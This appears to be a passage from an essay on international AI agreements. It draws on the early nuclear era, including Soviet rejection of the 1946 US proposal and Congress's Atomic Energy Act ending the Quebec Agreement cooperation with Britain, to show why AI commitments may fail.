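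Stalin ordered an urgent atomic programme in August 1945 rather than rely on American restraint, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs, but only after an international system of control was working. The Soviet government rejected that sequence, which would have left the Americans with their weapons while others accepted controls. A rival with a realistic chance of catching up on AI might also prefer to build its own systems rather than trust a promise or start a war.

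### How Congress broke a promise to Britain

The Atomic Energy Act also shows how a domestic law can break an international promise. British scientists had helped develop the bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill promised that their countries would never use it against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. A year later they agreed that full cooperation should continue after the war unless both governments decided to end it.

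Both agreements were secret, and the legislators who wrote the 1946 Act generally did not know about them. The Act, which Truman signed, sharply restricted sharing nuclear information with any foreign country, including Britain. Congress was trying more to protect an American secret than to betray an ally, but the cooperation promised to Britain largely ended.

The Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the atomic bomb. Senators who learned of the agreement in 1947 were appalled that a foreign government had this power, and they wanted it removed while Congress was considering economic aid for Europe. Britain, which had decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, gave up the veto in January 1948 in return for limited technical cooperation. The American promise of restraint ended because the United States, the stronger state, no longer wanted to be bound by it and Britain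 needed American help.

The case concerned an ally rather than a rival, and Roosevelt and Churchill never asked Congress to approve their promises. An AI agreement that Congress had debated and passed into law would be harder to break by accident. But the Act's popularity shows that legislators may care more about keeping a technological lead than about reassuring foreigners. Britain did not regain close nuclear cooperation until 1958, after it had tested a hydrogen bomb and Congress had changed the law.
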